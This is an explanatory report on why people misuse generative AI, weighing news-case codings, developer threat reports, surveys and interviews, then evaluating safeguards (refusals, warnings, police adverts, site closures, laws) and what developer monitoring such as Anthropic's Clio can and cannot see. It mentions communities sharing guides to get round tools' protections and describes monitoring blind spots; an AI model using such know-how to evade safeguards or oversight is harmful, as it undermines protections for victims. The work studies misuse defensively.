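No available source directly measures what share of AI misuse is done for social reasons. Researchers have sorted news stories by the misuser's apparent goal, AI developers publish cases they have investigated, and surveys and interviews ask people why they made fakes. These sources count different things and miss different people, so nobody can combine them into one percentage. But their gaps are fairly predictable, so it is possible to judge whether each source understates or overstates how common social motives are.

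### News stories from 2023 and 2024

In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google sorted 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024 by main goal, choosing one for each case from a list of 16. They found the cases by scanning social media, blogs and news sites.

| Main goal | Share |
|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | 27% |
| Monetisation and profit | 21% |
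| Scams and fraud | 18% |
| Research | 15% |
| Harassment | 6% |
| Reach (getting a message or brand seen) | 4% |
| Unclear | 2% |
| Parody | 2% |
| Six other goals, including terrorism and cyberattacks | 6% |

These are shares of 249 uses of a tactic, such as impersonating someone or creating fake accounts, not of the 191 cases. An influence campaign that combined two tactics therefore counted twice as much as a single joke picture.

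None of the 16 goals is amusement, status or belonging. The pupil's picture of his sobbing classmate would probably count as harassment, which Marchal and colleagues define as trying to intimidate, pressure, annoy or upset someone. A mocking video of a celebrity would count as parody. Posting an outrageous fake to gain followers might count as reach, and getting a chatbot to break its rules as a hobby might count as research.

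If every count under harassment, parody, reach and "unclear" had a social motive, the share would be 14 per cent. The true share could be higher, because some people who posted fakes of politicians may have done so for laughs. It could also be lower, because a firm that copies a competitor's website to get more visitors counts under reach but has a commercial motive.

Recording only the main goal also hides mixed motives. If 100 fraudsters all wanted money first and their friends' admiration second, none would be recorded as having a status motive. The researchers inferred goals from news coverage, which they call making "an educated guess".

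Half of the 22 counts involving sexual images of adults were coded as monetisation, mostly because people sold fakes of celebrities or charged for digitally undressing people in photos. The coding records that the sellers wanted money but leaves out what their customers wanted.

Marchal and colleagues warn that journalists favour sensational stories and may overlook less noticeable harm. A fake that embarrasses one pupil seldom makes the news, so their figures probably understate social misuse. The figures also cover a period that ended almost two years before Grok users began using it publicly to undress people in images.

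Public databases, including one run by the OECD, also record AI incidents, but they sort them by harm, according to Marchal and colleagues, so readers can't tell from the categories why people acted. Counting entries would be misleading too, because one entry can cover a single picture or a whole craze. For example, the OECD described the homeless man hoaxes in Ireland in one report, although several families were probably involved.

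### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly describe people they have banned for misuse. The table sorts 24 cases from 2026 by apparent aim. It includes the cyber and influence cases from Anthropic's September report, which also covers surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of its models.

| Report | Money | Influence or politics | Spying or recruitment | Amusement or status |
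|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, September 2026, cyber | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic, September 2026, influence | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 16 | 3 | 0 |

The two cases motivated by money in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) were scams that probably originated in Cambodia. In one, fake receptionists from a dating service won the trust of Indonesian men, then passed them to a "mentor" who pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". Both cases in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) involved accounts probably based in China.

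Anthropic describes nine influence operations. Four served governments or state media, two were run by commercial firms, two by individuals working on domestic politics, and one by people linked to an exiled opposition movement. Its cyber cases include a lone French-speaking activist who targeted a political movement, broke into at least 14 organisations and built a tool to search by name for people affiliated with the movement.

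The 2025 reports described similar cases. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten, including a job scam, comment spam and covert influence attempts. According to Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale*, Anthropic's August report also had ten, including a shop for stolen card details and a romance-scam bot.

Some people in these cases may have cared about an audience, even though the count for amusement and status is zero. One user in OpenAI's February report wrote an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, and said the purpose was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. In October 2025, OpenAI linked some makers of malicious software to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the makers had posted evidence of their work in the groups' Telegram channel. They may have been boasting, advertising or both. Two members of a Chinese-speaking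 espionage group in Anthropic's report were undergraduates. One was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so he had good reason to want to look impressive, whatever the operation was for.

Developers' reports favour organised campaigns partly because developers select for them. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and picks the most notable and novel ones. In 2025, it described its Threat Intelligence team as looking for sophisticated cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) presents such reports as a way to help governments and industry stop "adversaries and other malicious actors", and a case study of a boy who made four pictures and stopped would do little to help with that.

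Organised campaigns are also easier to recognise than single jokes. A man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py", which produced invented headlines in batches of 15. A Kenyan operator asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time. Investigators can search for habits like these, and tips from Meta, OpenAI and a group that tracks Russian mercenaries also led to cases in the 2026 reports. A single joke leaves no such pattern, and the request behind it may be ambiguous. OpenAI noted in October 2025 that a meaningful share of suspicious requests could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A request for a picture of a crying girl is an example.

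A larger sample has a similar gap. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample was limited to accounts with enough detail to identify the attack techniques, and the typical account used 16 techniques. Someone who asked for one malicious script to impress a friend would probably have left too little detail to be included.

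Guru and colleagues recorded techniques and risk but not motives, so their data can't distinguish people who misused AI to steal from people who did it to show off. Their risk score adds up points for the user, the model's contribution and the impact, so an account can score highly even when its intent is unclear. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, because an inexperienced user could create something dangerous while experimenting.

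All these reports depend on people using a model that its developer can monitor. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, Schneier (2025) predicted in June 2025 that within a year misusers would be running models on their own computers, where developers couldn't monitor them. He was partly right. OpenAI's February 2026 report mentions Chinese operators who used locally run models, but many other people were still misusing ChatGPT and Claude. Many makers of sexual fakes already couldn't be monitored, because they used open software on their own machines.

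### What young people say about their deepfakes

Surveys can include people whom no journalist or investigator would notice. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, surveyed young people in Australia, France, Germany, India, the UK and the US in May 2026. *Why AI literacy is the new safety imperative* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of respondents aged 13 to 24 had made a deepfake of someone else. The question covered all deepfakes, not just sexual ones.

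Most of the young people who had made deepfakes did it for creativity, fun or entertainment, but 35 per cent gave a hostile reason. Twelve per cent wanted to upset someone or make them look bad, the same share wanted to retaliate, and 11 per cent wanted to tease or harass someone. About one in ten of all the young people surveyed had made a deepfake with hostile intent.

Of the makers, 53 per cent said their deepfake had caused "drama" or "conflict" among people they knew. Even if that group included everyone who gave a hostile reason, at least 18 per cent of makers caused trouble without giving one. Some of them may have misjudged a joke, which might not count as misuse.

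The survey can't show how much misuse is social. A deepfake of a willing friend as an astronaut counts towards the 30 per cent, and people can make deepfakes for "fun" without showing them to anyone. Snap describes the fakes as "involving their peers", but the figure is for deepfakes of "someone else", who could be a celebrity. The published total of 9,005 respondents also includes parents, so it is unclear how many young people made deepfakes. Snap plans to release the full results in February 2027.

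Still, the ranking agrees with surveys of adults who made sexual deepfakes, in which fun and showing off were also leading reasons. Two surveys with different questions and age groups are better evidence than either alone, although both rely on people's own accounts of their motives.

### What makers of political fakes say

Political fakes make up much of the opinion manipulation reported in news stories, and some look like jokes. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to people who counter manipulation, such as fact-checkers and officials. In India they also interviewed creators, including political consultants, influencers and advertisers.

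The Indian makers mainly wanted to persuade people, and often made it obvious that they had used AI. One consultant gave a candidate's picture a cartoonish look because supporters would accept its message whether or not it seemed real. Persuasion is an instrumental motive, even when the picture is funny.

A technology reporter, by contrast, said that people in India used deepfakes for only two purposes: reaching voters and making political memes "for shits and giggles". His remark is weaker evidence than a deepfake maker's own account because he was describing other people's motives. But he may have seen more amateur work than the researchers, who recruited mostly experts and professionals.

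Some fakes could fit either account. In one, somebody put two opposition leaders' faces into a Bollywood scene where the characters lament their failures. The maker could have wanted votes for a rival, laughs from friends or both. Marchal and colleagues' method would require classifying the fake as either opinion manipulation or parody.

The interviews also suggest that concern for reputation can prevent misuse. Balram Vishwakarma, who founded a social media marketing firm, said that at 21 he considered making quick money but decided against it because people in his small industry would find out and stop giving him work. His worry was largely about income, but it depended on what others thought of him. Incident counts can't include the fakes that people decided not to make for this reason. The people behind anonymous accounts have much less reputation to lose, and Daepp and colleagues did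 not interview them.

### How the sources are biased

| Source | What it counts | Who is missing | Likely effect on the social share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | Tactics in cases the media reported | People whose acts never made the news | Too low |
| Incident databases | Entries, each covering one act or many | People whose acts nobody recorded | Too low when one entry covers a craze |
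| OpenAI's and Anthropic's case studies | Operations | People who make a few requests and stop | Far too low |
| Guru and colleagues | Banned accounts with detailed records | Brief users, and anyone misusing AI for something other than hacking | Unknown, because motive isn't recorded |
| Snap | Young people who made any deepfake | Adults, and people who misuse AI in other ways | Too high if readers treat every deepfake as misuse |
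| Surveys on sexual deepfakes | People who admit making or sharing them | People who hide it, including extortionists | Probably too high |
| Daepp and colleagues | People who agreed to an interview | Amateurs and anonymous trolls | Too low |

The true share is therefore almost certainly well above zero, the share in developers' case studies. Social motives are probably common among people who make fakes of someone they know, and may be the most common motives among young makers. Most known cases of fraud and organised influence clearly have practical goals. To get an overall share, researchers would have to decide what to count and find out how many acts of each kind occur.

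### Counting acts, victims or severity

Suppose three kinds of AI misuse occur in a country in one month. Pupils make 1,000 humiliating pictures of 200 classmates for laughs. Fraudsters send 50 batches of scam messages and take money from 5,000 people. One man with a political cause uses a chatbot to plan an attack for it that kills ten people.

To compare severity, someone has to weight each harm. Here each scam victim counts for 1 point, each humiliated pupil for 5 and each death for 1,000.

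| | Acts | Victims | Severity points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures made for laughs | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Scams | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Political attack | 1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Share done for social reasons | 95% | 4% | 6% |

The pictures rank first by number of acts, the scams by number of victims and the attack by severity. A company deciding how many moderators to hire might reasonably care most about the number of acts, while one setting a threshold for extreme harm would care most about severity. The two companies could therefore disagree about whether social motives matter, even if both described the month accurately.

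The severity figure also depends heavily on how many points each harm gets. If each humiliated pupil counted for 50 points instead of 5, the social share would rise from 6 to 40 per cent. The figure depends even more on one man's motive. If the man who killed ten people had done it to become famous, the social share would be 69 per cent with the original points and nothing else changed.

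## Which safeguards stop people who misuse AI for an audience?

Safeguards can make misuse harder, riskier or less rewarding, and which of these works best depends on what the misuser wants. Roughly speaking, a person acts when

goal value + audience reward > effort + expected punishment

Goal value is how much the person misusing AI values a practical result, such as money, and audience reward is how much he values other people's reactions. Expected punishment is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting it. The table applies this rule to a joker and an extortionist, using made-up units.

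| Person | Goal value | Audience reward | Effort | Expected punishment | Does he act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joker | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes (4 against 1.5) |
| Extortionist | 50 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Yes (50 against 6) |
| Joker, more effort | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | No (4 against 6.5) |
| Extortionist, more effort | 50 | 0 | 6 | 5 | Yes (50 against 11) |
| Joker, more effort that friends admire | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0.5 | Yes (9 against 6.5) |

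Raising the effort from 1 to 6 stops the joker and hardly affects the extortionist. But in the last row, the joker also gains a point of admiration for each added point of effort, so the extra effort no longer stops him.

Let *x* be the added effort and *k* the admiration that each point of it earns. The joker starts with 2.5 points to spare, so he gives up only when

(1 − *k*) × *x* > 2.5

If nobody admires the effort (*k* = 0), anything over 2.5 extra points of effort will stop him. If *k* is one half, it takes more than 5. If *k* is 1, no amount of extra effort will stop him, and above 1 the safeguard makes the act more attractive.

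The size of *k* depends partly on the audience. The pupil's friends are laughing at his classmate, so they don't care how hard the picture was to make, whereas the 4chan contestants praised one another's skill. It probably also depends on the kind of effort. Getting round a refusal gives someone a story to boast about, but waiting a day for an app to approve an account doesn't. Delays, fees and identity checks may therefore work better against show-offs than a filter that feels like a puzzle, though this is an inference from the rule, not an experimental result.

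The rule is crude because people often act on impulse. It also treats each person separately, but once someone shares a bypass, the effort for the next joker falls back to about 1.

### Friction and refusals

Friction should work best if much misuse is opportunistic. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, describes a theory that all crime results from an interaction between a person and a situation, and that even people who normally obey the law may offend in the right circumstances. If the same is true of AI misuse, a small obstacle should put off many people who have no strong reason to act.

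Some evidence comes from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Teenagers use them to disrupt online games and exams, and police have repeatedly made them harder to find. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters in December 2022. More than half came back, usually within a day and under a similar name. The revived sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors, even though customers only had to find the new address.

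Seizure notices at the old addresses may have scared some customers away. But many probably went to competitors, since attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 per cent. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had little effect, and the overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most. A small obstacle drove most customers away from individual sites but did much less to reduce attacks, because other booters were just as easy to use.

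A refusal by one image generator has the same weakness, because it adds only the effort of finding another, which may take a minute. Fontana and colleagues found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures of real people after X's restrictions, but it is unclear how many users the restrictions deterred.

The website CivitAI, where people share image models, later banned deepfakes of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation that found people had moved about 5,000 deepfake models to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face forbids using models for sexual images made without consent, but relies on reports and moderators to enforce this. The move shows that a few committed people will save a whole collection, but not how many casual users, the people friction should stop, followed it.

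Communities also make misuse easier for newcomers. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the largest public site for sexual deepfakes before it closed. They read 25 guides and tutorial threads, containing 1,229 posts, and found that members got around protections developers had built into their tools. A newcomer could follow instructions from other members instead of having to work out the methods alone.

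### Warnings

The best evidence on warnings comes from people who didn't know they were in an experiment. For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues set up a men's fitness website. Its adverts promised free access to a fake pornography site for anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The 528 visitors who clicked were probably mostly Australian men aged 18 to 32.

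The researchers randomly sent some visitors straight to the fake site's entrance. The others first saw a full-screen warning that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. Without a warning, 60 per cent tried to enter, compared with 43 per cent of those who saw a text warning and 38 per cent of those who saw the same text with an animation of an arrest. The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

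About half of those who saw a warning turned back immediately. Among people who reached the entrance, 79 per cent of those who had seen a warning tried to go in, compared with 64 per cent of those who had not. This suggests that the warnings filtered out people who were only half interested, as the rule would predict for anyone with little to gain.

A warning also adds a little friction, because the visitor must click past it. An earlier trial by the same team helps separate the two effects. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022) tested four warnings on 419 people trying to reach a fake site for "barely legal" pornography. Without a warning, 27 per cent turned back, compared with 38 to 52 per cent of those who saw one, depending on the wording.

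Visitors had to click to dismiss each of the four warnings, so the click itself probably explains no more than the 11 percentage points that the weakest warning added. The warnings that police can trace visitors and that the material may be illegal were more effective than the warnings about harm to viewers and harm to the women in the pictures. Each group had only 65 to 100 people, so the exact differences are uncertain.

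CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective", but the trials measured whether men tried to enter a website, not whether they shared a picture. More importantly, unlike jokers, the men had no audience and were seeking pornography, so the results apply most directly to people who make sexual deepfakes for private use. A joker has so little to gain that a small increase in expected punishment might stop him too, but he could also post a screenshot of the warning to get another laugh.

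Teenagers may react differently from adults. Prichard and colleagues describe an earlier study in which teenagers, compared with adults, thought a warning that police might be called would be less effective, possibly because they didn't believe it. The researchers expect a plain statement of the law to avoid this problem, but legal and ethical rules kept them from testing it on anyone under 18.

*Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports interviews with people arrested for such offences. Most remembered no warnings, and those who did had ignored them. This is weak evidence against warnings, because anyone who heeded one was much less likely to be arrested and interviewed. It does suggest that warnings won't stop everyone, which the trials also found.

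### Police advertisements

Police can warn a tool's users even when the company behind it won't. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts told young users that denial-of-service attacks are illegal.

*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared attacks on British and American targets, using decoy machines that attackers tried to exploit. Attacks on each country were indexed to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, so attacks on Britain stopped growing.

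The comparison is persuasive because young gamers in the two countries use many of the same forums, but only the British saw the adverts. Other causes are still possible. Just before the campaign began, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old for his part in a well-known booter, and attacks on Britain fell by about 20 per cent, but that drop lasted only three weeks and can't explain a flat trend lasting six months. The comparison also assumes that attackers mostly choose targets in their own country, because attacks were counted by the victim's country.

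Collier and colleagues call the reduction lasting, but their data show a large spike in August, followed by renewed growth. Vu and colleagues later reported that the apparent effect vanished shortly after the adverts stopped. Six months of adverts cost a few thousand pounds, so police could afford to keep them running. Police elsewhere in Europe copied the idea, and *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns from 2021 and 2022. According to Vu and colleagues, adverts in other European countries had mixed short-term effects.

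The adverts may have worked partly because people saw them in private, when they had no friends to impress by ignoring them. Highly visible police action can lead to more attacks. After Dutch police led an operation against a booter called Webstresser in April 2018, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent for four weeks. Collier and colleagues believe this was retaliation. Attacks fell in most of the other countries they examined.

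Police have since tried to make booters seem untrustworthy as well as illegal. The National Crime Agency set up fake ones and showed a warning to people who registered. Online discussions suggested that the whole operation made users feel less safe and led some sellers to quit. This approach might also work for deepfake apps, since someone who suspects that police run the app has a reason to hesitate even if his friends would love the picture.

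### Removing the audience

Closing a community takes away its members' audience, along with the advice and tools they share. In October 2016, HackForums closed the section where booters advertised. Collier and colleagues found that attacks worldwide were about 30 per cent lower than expected for 13 weeks, a longer reduction than followed any of the arrests, seizures or court cases they measured. But the section was also a marketplace, so the loss of an audience may not have been the reason.

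The evidence from Reddit is mixed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites a study of Reddit's 2015 ban on hateful communities as evidence that bans can reduce activity and abuse on the site that imposes them. However, some people move elsewhere. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reports that Reddit's 2017 ban on a forum for "incels" led to two independent forums, which grew quickly. Members of another banned community, r/The_Donald, posted less on their new site, but their posts were more toxic.

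#### Kiwi Farms

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson's main case is Kiwi Farms, the largest forum devoted to harassing people. In August 2022, a member made a false report that brought armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist. She started a campaign for technology companies to drop the forum. The security company Cloudflare did so on 3 September, and others followed. The forum went offline several times that autumn.

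Users moved to Telegram while the forum was down, but most of the activity returned when it came back online. By the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits were about half their earlier level. About half of the 5,159 most active members stayed, compared with 13 per cent of the 52,430 casual ones.

That fits the idea that obstacles mostly stop people with little at stake, but the 13 per cent figure exaggerates the effect. The casual group seems to include everyone who had posted a little since 2013, many of whom must have lost interest long before the campaign. The halving of activity is a better measure.

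The campaign also gave the forum attention. Searches for it rose sevenfold when Cloudflare withdrew, and visits briefly rose by about half. Nearly 1,500 newcomers joined, and their posts were more than twice as toxic as usual for about two weeks. People who enjoy notoriety may find a public fight with a technology company rewarding. The campaigners lost interest within weeks, but the forum's owner kept working to get it back online.

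#### MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes began because Reddit banned its deepfake community in February 2018, and many members moved to the new site. Han and colleagues report relatively little activity there for the first few years, so the ban may have delayed the community's growth. By November 2023, the site had 43,000 sexual deepfake videos with more than 1.5 billion total views.

On 5 May 2025, the site announced that it was closing because a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one shock and looked for changes on three other sites. They estimated what would have happened otherwise from a weighted mix of other pornography sections on the same site.

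| Site and section | Average weekly change in posts compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 |
| Website B, fakes | No clear change |
| Website B, celebrities | No clear change |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board, 86 per cent asked for sexual deepfakes. The targets included girlfriends, colleagues and classmates, and most seemed to be private individuals. These figures provide little evidence that closing the biggest site reduces the abuse.

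They are weaker evidence that the closure pushed people to the other sites. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, before either event, and 4chan had just recovered from an outage. Image generators were also spreading quickly. If more people were making AI pictures, the deepfake sections would have grown faster than ordinary pornography even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open.

Judging by the number of contributors, too, some of Website A's growth probably came from people who had never posted on MrDeepFakes. Website A gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected for 23 weeks, or roughly 2,550 in all, whereas Han and colleagues had counted only 1,880 people who uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because someone who returned after two quiet months counted as newly active again, and former viewers may have started posting.

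These cases suggest that closing a site helps only if its members can't easily find a similar audience elsewhere. A forum with its own jokes and reputations is hard to replace, which may be why Kiwi Farms users didn't move to its main competitor. Someone requesting a fake anonymously can post on any board with enough readers. The pupil's audience would be even harder to remove, because it is eleven people who see one another every day.

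### Laws and app stores

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data, which end in September 2025, can't show whether the removal requirement works. The data suggest that the prospect of the law deterred few people.

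Removal within 48 hours can spare a victim months of further sharing, but it is too slow to stop the person who posted the fake from reaching an audience. The pupil got his laughs within minutes, and the fake of Taylor Swift that spread widely on X stayed up for less than a day. On 4chan, posts often disappear before anyone could process a removal request. A website's operators can also ignore the law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that Website A, whose servers appear to be linked to Belize, honours removal requests.

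The European Union has targeted the tools by banning AI apps that undress people in photos. The ban, which also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. It is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. By the rule above, it should most affect people like the pupil, who would use whatever app came up first, and have much less effect on someone willing to install software on his own computer.

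App stores and search engines don't need a new law to make abusive tools harder to find. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that Apple and Google each removed dozens of undressing apps after press coverage. It also quotes a letter complaining that searches for phrases such as "undress apps" returned direct links and lists of the top-rated apps, without warnings. By contrast, booters have almost vanished from search results since the National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests in 2024. Companies could also remove undressing apps from search results, though the effect on abuse is untested.

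Laws can also change what companies do before any court case. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that CivitAI changed its policies because it expected closer scrutiny. But pressure on companies can move the trade abroad, out of the law's reach. After the United States passed laws against online sex trafficking in 2018, two large sex-advertising sites shut, and within months sites abroad had more adverts and visits.

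Survey evidence suggests that sexual deepfakes persist even in countries with laws that specifically address them. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries in 2023. Of these, 1.8 per cent admitted to some form of sexual deepfake abuse and 2.2 per cent reported being victims, and both groups included people in countries with such laws. The researchers conclude that these laws are an inadequate deterrent.

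That conclusion goes a little too far, because a single survey can't show how much abuse there would have been without the laws. Some respondents may also have acted before a law existed or without knowing about it. A fairer conclusion is that passing a law doesn't by itself raise expected punishment much. None of the ten makers whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed had faced legal consequences, so their expected punishment was probably close to zero. Even a modest but believable risk could stop a joker, who has only 2.5 points to spare. To stop the extortionist, the risk would have to be worth 44 points more.

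Laws also make warnings credible, because an app can't truthfully tell a user that he is about to commit a crime unless a law makes the act criminal.

### What friends can do

Friends can reduce the audience reward. Suppose each of the four laughing faces in the pupil's group chat is worth one point to him. If only one friend laughs, two say nothing, and one tells him to take the picture down, which takes away a point, his reward falls from 4 to 0. He then has no reason to make another, whatever app he has. This wouldn't affect an extortionist, who doesn't care what the pupil's friends think.

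Bystander programmes teach people to object or get help when they see abuse. Friends' comments had greater influence in Montgomery and colleagues' study, which gives some reason to expect these programmes to work. But the study used imagined situations and didn't involve deepfakes, so it doesn't show that a school programme would reduce them.

Such a programme would probably need to do more than explain that deepfakes are harmful. Most young people in Thorn's survey already believed this, as did the adults in Umbach and colleagues' ten-country survey. But Umbach and colleagues also describe two earlier studies in which people were more tolerant of deepfakes that were entertaining or funny. A pupil may therefore disapprove of deepfakes in general and still laugh at one he is shown.

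People who object also risk losing status for spoiling the joke. In Deon's group, a couple of members raised concerns and the rest overruled them. Schools might do better to start with very popular pupils, who can object without losing much status and whose approval other pupils want. This is a guess based on the research into status, and the approach could backfire with pupils just below the top, who were the most aggressive in Faris and Felmlee's study.

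Online communities sometimes set their own limits, but members can break them without penalty if nobody enforces them. The rules of MrDeepFakes allowed only well-known celebrities and banned scenes of rape, abuse or humiliation. Han and colleagues checked 1,942 of the people who appeared most often and found that 14 per cent fell far short of the site's definition of a celebrity. About 2 per cent of the videos matched searches for the sort of violence and humiliation that the rules banned.

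Han and colleagues also describe research on contributors to an open-source deepfake tool, who believed the best way to control its use was to refuse technical help to anyone who wanted it for sexual content. The contributors couldn't stop people from downloading the tool, but beginners often need help, and experienced users could choose whom to help.

### Which safeguards work against whom

The table compares the main safeguards. "Tested" means researchers measured an effect on behaviour, though often in a different setting. "Inference" means the claim follows from the rule or from related research.

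| Safeguard | Someone who wants a reaction | Extortionist | If he runs an open-weight model himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, delays and fees | Inference: stop many casual users, but may attract people who gain admiration by beating them | Inference: little effect | Out of reach |
| Warnings inside a tool | Inference: help if seen in private. Tested only on men seeking pornography | Inference: little effect | Out of reach |
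| Police search adverts | Tested on booters: stopped growth in attacks on Britain while they ran | Inference: little effect | Can reach him while he is searching for a model |
| Closing a community | Tested: halved activity on Kiwi Farms. Deepfake activity rose elsewhere after MrDeepFakes closed | Inference: little effect, since he can contact victims directly | Can remove advice and audience, but not his copy |
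| Removal within 48 hours | Inference: limits later harm but comes too late to spoil the joke | Inference: limits harm if he posts the image, but not if he sends it privately | Applies however he made the image |
| Bans on undressing apps | Inference: stop some casual users | Inference: little effect | Can remove download sites, but not his copy |
| Objections from friends | Inference: could remove the reward | Inference: no effect | Work however he made the image |

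An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Once someone has a copy, its developer can't make it refuse requests or show warnings, and can't charge the user or close their account. The user can also keep running the model after a website bans it, as the move of 5,000 models from CivitAI to Hugging Face suggests.

Running a model at home still takes some effort. Han and colleagues found that makers of deepfake videos struggled to get enough pictures of the target's face, learn the software and find a powerful enough computer. These obstacles are shrinking, since one photo is now enough for a still image and some makers use free online services for computing power. They also matter less to someone joking with friends, who may laugh at a clumsy fake as much as at a convincing one.

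## What can monitoring see when misuse spreads through groups?

Monitoring can show an AI developer that many people are doing the same thing, but it rarely shows why, because the audience they want to impress is usually in a group chat or forum the developer can't see. Monitoring is also bad at finding the rare user who is planning violence among the many who joke or boast about it, so a developer that reports users to the police has to decide how many mistakes it will accept.

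### Where a developer can look

| What the developer examines | What it can reveal about motive | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One request | What the person wants made, and sometimes the target | What the result is for |
| One conversation | The reasons the person gives and the changes they ask for | Whether those reasons are true |
| One account over time | Repetition, escalation or a quick loss of interest | Anything the person does elsewhere |
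| Many accounts together | Copying, and how fast an idea is spreading | Where the idea came from, and rare individuals |
| Other platforms | Who saw the result and how they reacted | Private and encrypted chats |

Suppose the maker of the pupil's image app monitors as much as it can. It can't tell from his first request, for a girl sobbing in a canteen, why he wants the picture. If he later types "make it worse, they loved the last one", it can tell from the word "they" that he has an audience. His account shows four pictures of the same girl in one evening, so he probably isn't just trying out the app. If two of his friends upload the same photo, the maker can guess that a group is involved. But the laughing faces and the friend's request for more appear only in the chat, which the maker can't see.

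Monitoring many accounts together can mislead. Thirty accounts that send nearly the same request within an hour could belong to people taking up a forum challenge or to a class doing its homework. It also reduces users' privacy, because the AI's developer can't notice that a pupil came back three times unless it keeps records of everyone's visits.

### Summarising conversations in bulk

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study large numbers of conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An AI model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, and is instructed to leave out private details. Software then groups conversations on similar topics, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Finally, the system arranges the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can move from "writing" to "writing a dark comedy" without opening anyone's conversation.

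Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it recovered the right categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can identify what conversations are about. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can miss sarcasm, misread slang and fail to capture what a user intends, all of which matter for telling a joke from a threat.

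In ordinary use, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. But Clio doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from such summaries.

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they turn off those last two protections, and a small number of authorised people can trace the results to individual accounts. They have a good reason, since a rule that hides small groups would hide eleven friends. But the privacy tests on ordinary runs offer little reassurance to someone whose conversation turns up in a safety run.

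Clio has found networks of accounts that nobody could have recognised from one conversation. In one network, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for a single violation of that kind, but it removed these because they were coordinated.

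That policy could cause trouble when people treat misuse as a game. If 300 forum members copy one successful prompt, their conversations may look like the work of one person with 300 accounts. A developer that mistook them for one person would punish a casual copier more harshly than someone who did the same thing alone. Investigators therefore need other evidence of who controls the accounts, and Anthropic has people review suspicious groups before it acts.

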